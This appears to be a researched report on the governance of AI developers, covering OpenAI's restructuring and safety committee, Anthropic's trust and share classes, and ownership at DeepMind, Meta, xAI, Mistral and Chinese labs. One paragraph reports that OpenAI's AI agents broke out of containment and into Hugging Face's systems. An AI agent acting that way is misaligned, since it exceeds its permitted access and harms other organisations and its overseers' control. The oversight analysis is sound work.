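Reporters have used the mission statements on OpenAI's yearly tax returns to track its priorities. The 2016 statement included helping the world to "build safe AI technology". In 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI removed the references to safety and financial return in its 2024 tax filing, submitted in November 2025, which gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

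The wording on the tax return changed, but the shorter sentence was not new. Not For Private Gain had quoted it from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The mission line on a tax return is the filer's own summary, and rewriting it does not amend the certificate. Critics still treat the rewording as a change of mission. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that campaigners gave the company a year after the deal, accuses it of having "quietly dropped" safety during the restructuring.

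The legal purpose had also changed, but earlier. The 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", whereas the purpose that Not For Private Gain quoted in 2025 concerned the benefits of AGI. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the new company would adopt the Charter as its principles, and the Charter still contains a section on long-term safety. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's certificate doesn't include the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival, so that promise probably isn't legally binding on the company.

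### What the attorneys general obtained

The Delaware and California attorneys general had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. They secured 20 concessions in exchange for not opposing the deal. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that their decision depended on OpenAI keeping to the conditions, and that they reserved the right to go to court.

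The most important concession is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. The rule covers little else, so directors can still weigh profit when they decide on lobbying, for example. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which matters it counts as "safety and security".

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board is responsible for applying this rule to model releases. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that August, OpenAI listed Altman as a member, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee the next month, and Kolter became its chair. Under the agreements, the SSC can require safety measures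 "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The chair may not serve on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

A board consent dated September 15, 2024, apparently sets out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in more detail. OpenAI has published neither that consent nor the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the SSC may stop a release, but they can't confirm which other decisions must go to it.

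Most of the remaining concessions are ways to monitor the company. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law alone would not require it to share such an assessment with anyone but stockholders.

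### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update goes through the agreements term by term. This table gives the main ones, with later events added:

| Promise | What outsiders can establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | In force | Certificate of incorporation |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The rule is in force; critics doubt the practice | Certificate; accounts of security incidents |
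| SSC can delay or stop releases | The SSC has requested delays | Sworn testimony |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Met in September 2026 | Foundation's announcement |
| Most company directors are independent | Depends on the definition | Directors' known business interests |
| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Unclear | The services agreement is unpublished |
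| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Unclear | None public |
| Annual public report | None by September 2026 | Absence of a publication |

The best evidence that the SSC has any effect comes from the trial in *Musk v. Altman*. Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. The committee had delayed other releases by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

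Kolter testified under oath about events he would know firsthand as committee chair, so the delays very probably happened. But the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes doesn't include the models' names, the dates or the reasons. The delays could have come before the October 2025 agreements, and could have lasted only a few days. There is no public evidence that the SSC has stopped a release the company was determined to make, which would be a harder test of the committee's independence.

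The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, which would not have met the condition. The Foundation made the appointment, so it is the better source for the terms. OpenAI met the late-October deadline with several weeks to spare.

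Christiano also joined the SSC. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% over the next three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The annual report is supposed to supply some of that evidence. The company completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around a year later. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not seem to mention one, but the company may have posted it without press coverage.

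### The critics' doubts

The two boards have almost the same members. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation has the power to replace the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves. The agreements require these directors to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the training does not remove this conflict.

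Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six out of ten with such ties, including Altman. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), both run banks that are OpenAI customers. Under the agreements, the company's own board decides whether such a tie means a director is not independent. If independence only means not working for OpenAI, every director except Altman is independent.

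The *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from the Musk lawsuit, says that about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes. Altman also held about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. Court documents can establish the stakes and the contracts, but showing self-dealing would also require evidence that the people with stakes shaped the terms or that OpenAI got a bad deal. Records of who took part in each decision would help to settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

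Critics also doubt that the SSC has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation had no chief executive either, and had made its first full-time hires only that March. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That answer is reasonable as far as research goes, since the agreements don't require the Foundation to do any. But they do require it to oversee safety, and it is hard to see how a few part-time directors could do that without help for a company with thousands of employees.

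The doubts became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier containment failures that led up to the break-in. Critics see the incident as a sign that OpenAI wasn't putting the mission first, and Not For Private Gain marked its promise to do so "potentially noncompliant". A serious accident is some evidence of bad priorities, but a board that thought only about safety could also have missed the warning signs. Minutes of the directors' discussions would be much better evidence.

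OpenAI says in general terms that the structure is working and getting stronger. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the Foundation credited the attorneys general with improving its governance and said it wanted people who would "challenge prevailing assumptions". It has not answered the detailed requests for the SSC's written powers or the terms of the warrant.

### The planned share sale

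A stock market listing would require OpenAI to disclose some of this publicly. By June 9, 2026, it had filed preliminary paperwork for a listing (AP, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports that Not For Private Gain cites.

The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its special shares, which let it appoint directors, and that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the sale. Creating a new class of stock with votes for directors would require the Foundation's written approval, but if the current overlap continues, nine of the eleven people giving that approval would also be directors of the company seeking it.

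A public S-1 would replace the estimates of the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes with OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI would also have to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, so outsiders could read its account of deals like the one with Cerebras.

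## Who controls Anthropic, and how did outsiders find out?

Since Anthropic's public offering closed on November 20, 2026, two groups have had the power to choose its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four. The co-founders, voting through a company they own together, can elect the other three and decide almost everything else that stockholders vote on. Outsiders took more than three years to piece this together. Even a careful account written in 2023, mid-2024 or early October 2026 would have missed something important.

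### What the company described in 2023

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first major investment round, in 2021. The committee was to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company redesigned it with outside lawyers. In 2023 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which lets it elect and remove directors.

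That September, Anthropic explained the trust's purpose in terms of externalities, the harms a business imposes on people who never agreed to bear them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company, but the general public can't. The trust, a stockholder with no money at stake, was meant to weigh the public's interests too. Anthropic expected it to stay out of ordinary business and to matter in extreme cases, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders had reasons to test for catastrophic risks and not just to be first to market.

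The trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and left three ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the board, they could agree on one with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. In October 2023, Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the trust, described the third way as protecting stockholders from the trustees.

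### A blogger's doubts, and the certificate

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the size of the stockholder supermajority needed to overrule the trust, so outsiders could not tell how hard it was to reach. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might together hold enough shares. They might never need to use the power, since trustees who knew they could be overruled would have a reason to avoid a fight. He also inferred that the percentage was probably embarrassing, because Anthropic could easily have published it and hadn't.

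The certificates Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware the next month weakened that last argument. The thresholds of 75% and later 85% were fairly demanding, and an amendment affecting the trust also needed the support of 75% of the directors, which means four votes on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree to weaken it. Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything bad a small positive update. The S-1 later reduced the worry about Amazon and Google by showing that their class of stock generally has no votes.

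But his main objection still stood, because the certificate sets out the rights of the Class T stock, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who vote it. If stockholders could constrain the trustees by rewriting or enforcing that agreement, strong protection for the stock would not help much. He asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report on it. Anthropic published it more than two years later, when it filed to go public.

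The certificate was more specific than the 2023 account in other ways. The trust would gain its full rights on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than that by 2024, so the trust probably gained the right to elect a majority of the board years before the deadline. The certificate also entitled the trust to five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred to require notice at 2%, though he admitted he didn't know how much that would burden the company.

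### Filling the seats

The trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in 2023, but Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, did not join the board until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

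Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's choices four of the seven board seats, the majority promised in 2023. That majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned. The best description of the board before the listing is an October 2026 post by loops, who presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors: Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and investor Yasmin Razavi.

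An even split matters because of a rule that loops found in the certificate. If the directors tie, the chief executive breaks the tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. So while the seat was empty, Dario Amodei and two allies could have outvoted all three of the trust's directors. There is no sign that the board has ever divided this way. But the trust could have removed the possibility by filling the seat, which was still empty in late October, five months after Kreps left.

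Of the five trustees Anthropic's board picked in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and in mid-2024 Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had replaced neither. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at the time of the S-1 as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was vacant.

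Descriptions of how trustees are chosen have also changed. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the trustees would elect their successors. When it announced a new trustee early in 2026, it said the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, they decide by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. These could all describe the same procedure, but the 2023 description did not suggest that the company had any role.

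### How the founders' share came to light

The public learned about the founders' voting power through the press, starting with the August 2026 leak about extra votes. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* added that the company was asking existing stockholders to approve collective control by all seven founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) also mentioned a special class of stock for employees, whose votes would break ties on some corporate issues.

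Anybody relying on official documents would have missed all of this. Anthropic had just amended its certificate, on September 17, but the amendment did nothing for the founders. Its most visible change was to combine the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which made no practical difference because the single share has the same rights the thousand had. On October 7, loops described the company as it then was, with no founders' share, and predicted that a second, more interesting amendment would come just before the offering closed.

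Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal ran a story about how obscure the trust still was. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of the story, describes an opaque trust that can fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. It is doubtful that the trust can block decisions, because the 2023 account and loops' reading of the certificate both describe a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop the action through the directors it had chosen, which is weaker than a veto.

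Four days after that story, Anthropic made the trust agreement public by attaching it to its S-1. The old voting agreement is apparently still unpublished, since Rijo does not list it among the exhibits. Its absence matters mainly for establishing how free the trust was when it chose Hastings or Liddell.

Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) dates the final prospectus to November 19, the first day of trading. According to the amended S-1 of November 17, Anthropic would issue the founders' share immediately before the offering was completed, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on November 20. On this timetable, the founders did not yet have their 50.1% when public trading began.

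### The five classes of stock

The listed company has five classes of common stock. Classes A and N represent ownership in the usual sense. The other three exist only to assign votes, and their holders get no dividends or other money from them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share; at most 49.9% of the total |
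| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other three directors |
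| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |

Class N stock generally turns into Class A if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of Class A votes can grow without the company issuing new stock. Rijo found in the exhibits that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor.

The percentages in the table belong to separate votes, and Popular AI warns against adding the trust's board majority to the founders' 50.1%. The founders have no vote on the trust's four directors, and the trust has no vote on general matters.

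Earlier investors gave up more power under the new structure than the public did, although most commentary concerned the public's lack of it. Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering. By Lichtenberg's figures, that is between 6% and 7% of the company, so the buyers could not have outvoted anyone in any case. The venture investors, however, used to elect their own director. Anthropic created that seat in 2023 so that investors would be directly represented on the board "into the future", and in October 2026 Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, held it. Since the listing, the founders' share has decided elections to all three seats outside the trust's control. Razavi may well stay, but the founders can now replace her.

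### How one share can carry 50.1% of the votes

A normal share with extra votes has a fixed number of them, such as ten. The Class F share instead has however many votes it takes to make up 50.1% of the total. If all the other general votes come to V and the Class F share has x votes, then

x / (x + V) = 0.501, so x = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V.

The share therefore has about 1.004 votes for every vote held by others. If there were 10 billion Class A votes, it would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 5 billion Class A shares, it would have about 15.06 billion, still 50.1% of the total.

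The Class F share separates the founders' control from their wealth. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own 1.68 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company. If their shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, that tenth would give them about 53% of the votes. If they then gave away 80% of their stock, as they have pledged to do, and the donated shares dropped to one vote each, they would be left with 2% of the company's stock and about 17% of the votes. With the Class F share, they can make those donations without losing any control, because a founder can part with as much as 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the share votes.

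The founders control somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote, because they can also vote their own Class A shares. Some decisions may need more than a simple majority, though, and the Class F share alone isn't enough for those. The founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, including their own, to reach two-thirds of the total vote, and about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%.

### When founder control ends

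The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. Until then, the remaining founders decide by majority how to vote it. That takes four people if all seven remain, but only two if three remain. Control of the share could therefore pass to two people, possibly the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, without any change in the documents.

If the founders can't form a majority, the founders' share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the share's votes also go to it, so the public stockholders in effect decide. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore give ordinary investors more influence than at any other time before the share lapses.

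Because the trust's share doesn't expire, Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then be the strongest single voter, since it elects a majority of the board and scattered stockholders elect the rest. But "run" slightly overstates its power, because Popular AI reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

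### Who can change or end the trust?

Accounts differ on whether stockholders can override the trust. One widely repeated claim is that they can with 85% of the vote, but loops read the September 2026 certificate and found no provision that would let other stockholders do so.

Both can be right about the documents they come from. The 85% figure is from the certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024, where it was a condition for amending the terms that protect the trust. Meeting that condition may not be enough, however. Under another clause, as he read it, the Class T stock would last until the trust itself chose to convert it, and the company could not disempower the trust in the meantime. This seemed so inconsistent with the amendment rule that he suspected a misreading. Two years later, loops similarly found that converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's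 consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Delaware law also supports this reading, since it generally gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would damage its rights.

If the certificate gives stockholders no way to bypass the trustees, the "failsafe" that Anthropic described in 2023 must be in the trust agreement, as loops concluded. Stockholders would then change the body that votes the Class T share, not the share itself.

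| Action | Who has to agree | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares | The trust, plus supermajorities of several classes | loops on the certificate of September 2026 |
| Change the trust by agreement | The trustees and the board, or the trustees and the other stockholders | Anthropic, September 2023 |
| Change the trust or its powers without the trustees | A supermajority of stockholders | Anthropic, September 2023 |
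| Go to court to enforce the trust's terms | The company, or stockholders with a large enough holding for long enough | Morley and colleagues, October 2023 |

The last row worried Stein-Perlman, who thought a right to enforce the trust might be a loophole for controlling it. Someone he consulted told him that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. He passed this on as good news he had not verified.

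The trust's security depends on the third row, and the table's evidence for that row is three years old. Lichtenberg confirms that the trust's power can still be amended. The trust agreement attached to the S-1 sets the required vote, so any figure quoted for the listed company should come from there. The 85% figure and the "no override" finding apply only to a certificate that Anthropic has since replaced.

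Whatever the required supermajority is, the founders' share has probably changed who can reach it. Everyone else holds 49.9% of the general votes, so if the trust agreement counts votes in the usual way, investors cannot reach even a bare majority against the trust without the founders. In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried that profit-minded investors might easily reach the supermajority by themselves. Since the listing, the more realistic possibility is that the founders would reach it with investors' help.

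### Does the structure protect the mission?

The case in favor starts with takeovers and investor revolts, the usual ways a listed company abandons a public purpose. Neither can succeed at Anthropic while the founders stay united. If the founders abandon that purpose, they still can't elect a majority of the board. The trustees can, and they keep that power after the founders are gone. An executive who wanted to release a dangerous model to raise revenue would therefore answer to a board mostly chosen by trustees, who are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly.

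On the opposing side, Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. One way they might do so involves a single director's seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

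The seventh board seat decides the majority, because the trust can fill three seats as it likes and the founders can fill three. If the employees side with the committee, the trust can't install its preferred candidate in the seventh seat or remove a designated director who has come to side with management. The founders can't choose the director either, so this power is only a veto. If the veto left the seat empty, the board would be three against three, as in summer 2026. The chief executive would have the deciding vote if the tie-breaking rule that loops found is still in force after the listing.

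How much this weakens the trust depends on the employees. The obvious precedent is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but lost because the staff threatened to leave. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) uses the crisis's third anniversary to ask who at Anthropic could say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission. Anthropic has in effect written the staff's opinion into the rules for one seat. This might make the trust stronger, since trustees who won an employee vote would know that the staff would not leave en masse. It might also make the trustees timid, because most employees own stock or options and so have the kind of financial interest that the trustees are supposed to be free of. Many employees also joined because of the company's mission, and nobody outside has good evidence about whether the mission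 or the money would matter more to them.

The trust's influence on particular decisions is also indirect. Trustees can advise, and the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework required the board to consult them before changing the framework, but the board made the decision. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, their formal remedy would be to replace directors until the board agreed with them. Because that could take weeks and a release takes a day, the structure is better suited to correcting a company that drifts over several years than to stopping a single bad decision.

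Mowshowitz also criticizes the trustees themselves, whom he sees as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The cover of the S-1 describes trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", almost the same list as in 2023, when the trustees included Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The four in office in October 2026 had run charities, a think tank and a central bank, or done research in cosmology, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be excellent judges of character and institutions, which is most of what choosing directors requires, but they would have more trouble judging for themselves whether management's account of a model's risks was right.

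Stein-Perlman's suspicion that the trust was powerless looks too strong, because the trust has the right to elect most of the board and investors alone probably can't take that right away. But the trust's majority depends on a seat that other people can contest, and it did not keep all its seats filled even in the months before the largest share sale in history. The best evidence of its independence would be the appointment or removal of a director against the founders' wishes, but no such case had come to light by early December 2026. This could mean that the two sides had always agreed or that the trustees had avoided every fight they might lose.

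## What can be established about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs?

Outsiders know a good deal about OpenAI because a charity controls it, and about Anthropic because it sold shares under its own name. The other leading developers have different kinds of owners, in countries with different disclosure rules, so the gaps in their records vary by lab. For example, Z.ai in Beijing has published audited accounts but no safety framework, while Google DeepMind has a published safety framework but hasn't released accounts that cover the whole lab.

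### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. According to Alphabet's filings, in early 2025 they held just over half of all votes between them, so they could elect the entire board if they agreed.

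Those filings contain little about the lab itself. Until 2022, Alphabet grouped DeepMind's results with unrelated ventures such as self-driving cars. In 2023 it moved them into a category for costs shared across the company. Neither total shows what the lab spends. The filings also don't identify anyone below the board with the power to stop a model. Google has described internal safety councils on its website. But the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership", based on evidence up to June 3, 2026.

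Britain requires private companies to disclose more than Delaware does. DeepMind Technologies Limited files yearly accounts with Companies House, the UK register, and anyone can read them free within about nine months of the end of the financial year. They include the directors' names, the number of employees and total staff costs.

DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 and made a profit of about £44 million in 2020, when its revenue tripled to £826 million. Nearly all of that revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research, so the profit depended largely on what one part of Alphabet agreed to pay another. The accounts became less informative about the lab in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, because they still cover only the British company.

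DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but Google never published the board's membership. The Economist reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale would have put the board in control of any artificial general intelligence the lab built. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure of a kind that nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks that spring.

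Companies House records can confirm that DeepMind didn't become independent, since Google's group owned it throughout. But they don't show that anyone tried to make it independent. That attempt is known only through journalists and their unnamed sources, and the agreement about the ethics board is still unpublished. The records also can't settle questions about conduct, such as whether Google broke its safety pledges when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixty British lawmakers alleged that it did in a letter described by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

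### Meta

Voting control is simpler at Meta, where chief executive Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of the shares, again through stock with ten votes a share. Meta discloses in its filings that this makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

Through 2025 Meta reported its finances in two segments, apps and virtual reality, so its AI group's finances were not reported separately. Its February 2025 safety framework gave the best indication of who could stop a model, but it left the decision to a leadership team without naming the members. Who holds that role matters less at Meta than it would elsewhere, because Zuckerberg can replace the directors, who supervise the managers. If he wanted to release a model, nobody at Meta could hold it back for long.

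### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Around the end of that year, Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. Nevada law also required a yearly outside assessment of its impact and a published report, whereas Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

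xAI gave up this status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts from state records that CNBC had reported on. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. CNBC's story came out in August 2025, about fifteen months after the change. xAI had been a benefit corporation for only about fourteen months, so the public's mistaken belief lasted longer than the status itself. In May 2025, a year after the repeal, an article in Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had "opted to incorporate as public benefit corporations".

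Anyone could have found the change by ordering the Nevada record, but journalists had no particular reason to order it, since they had already reported the company's status and xAI did not announce the change. A reader who looked for the yearly report in 2025 and found none would have had a reason to check the register.

It is harder to judge how much the public lost. The stockholders who could have enforced xAI's duties were Musk and investors he had chosen, and they were unlikely to sue him for neglecting society. The report and the assessment were probably the most significant losses, because outsiders could have read them without permission.

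### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI then disappeared as a separate company in two steps. It bought X, Musk's social network, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026. The dates are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By the second amendment, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, xAI's holding company was no longer a corporation but a limited liability company.

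When a larger company absorbs a lab, less information about the lab usually becomes public, as happened with DeepMind. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI had the opposite effect because SpaceX was about to go public. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for about $75 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Because Musk had controlled all three companies, SpaceX had to restate its past accounts to include xAI and X for periods before it owned them. This gave outsiders audited figures for a period when xAI had published none.

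Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the AI segment's loss as $6.4 billion for 2025 and $2.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't isolate the lab's losses, because the segment combines the Grok models with X and with SpaceX's data centers, which also serve a competitor. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes a contract in the S-1 under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power. In SpaceX's first results after the listing, the AI segment's loss had fallen to $1.26 billion, and an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic. If so, the smaller loss may be due more to Anthropic's payments than to Grok.

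The filings are much clearer about control. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, and SpaceX expected him to have 82.4% afterward. His Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders separately elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. According to Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers wrote to object that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk would have to vote against himself to be fired.

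SpaceX, xAI's new owner, discloses a lot to its investors but leaves them very little power to act on it. It is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws use a 2025 Texas law to limit what shareholders can do. Shareholders need 3% of the shares, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million of stock can sue over the company's mission. SpaceX shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must hold 3% for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

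The risk factors, in which a company warns investors about what could go wrong, are the most informative part on safety. SpaceX acknowledges that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes create heightened risks, including exploitative imagery, and that authorities are investigating whether people used its products to make sexualized images of children. It lists California's SB 53 among the laws that could delay a release. It also admits that it hasn't finished setting up the AI segment's management team, controls and procedures. SpaceX had a legal reason to be candid, but these warnings don't establish how well xAI tests its models or whether it has kept its safety promises. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its safety thresholds to a release decision.

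### Mistral

Mistral, in Paris, is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form that lets the founders write most of the rules. The law requires a president but not a board. The French business register contains the articles of association and lists the president, but it doesn't include the shareholders' agreement, where investors usually put their vetoes and board seats. Since 2024, France has also restricted access to its list of companies' ultimate owners.

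Some of the best evidence about Mistral comes from an investor. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, announced that it was paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and would get a seat on its strategic committee. ASML is a listed company, so its shareholders could hold it to that statement. The committee is advisory, and there is no public sign that it can block a model's release.

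The Future of Life Institute urged Mistral in July 2026 to publish a full safety framework and a description of its governance. Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul. It may have an unpublished one, because it signed the EU's code of practice. The code requires developers of the most capable models to give their frameworks to the European Commission, but generally lets them keep the full text private.

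### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

According to the same index, none of these three Chinese developers had published a safety framework. Each was asked to describe its governance for the index. Their ownership, however, differs greatly.

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. China's company register lists shareholders, unlike Delaware's. Reporters used the Chinese register in early 2025 to trace about 84% of DeepSeek's ownership to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, partly through other entities. The register doesn't include voting agreements, or financial accounts that outsiders can use, and Chinese database companies have made it harder to search from abroad. Any ownership percentage should carry its date, since a new investor could change it without an announcement.

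Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its yearly report to the US regulator describes an arrangement that looks a little like Anthropic's trust. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, nominates a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can seat someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this rule takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. However, the partners run the business and must own its stock, whereas Anthropic's trustees may do neither.

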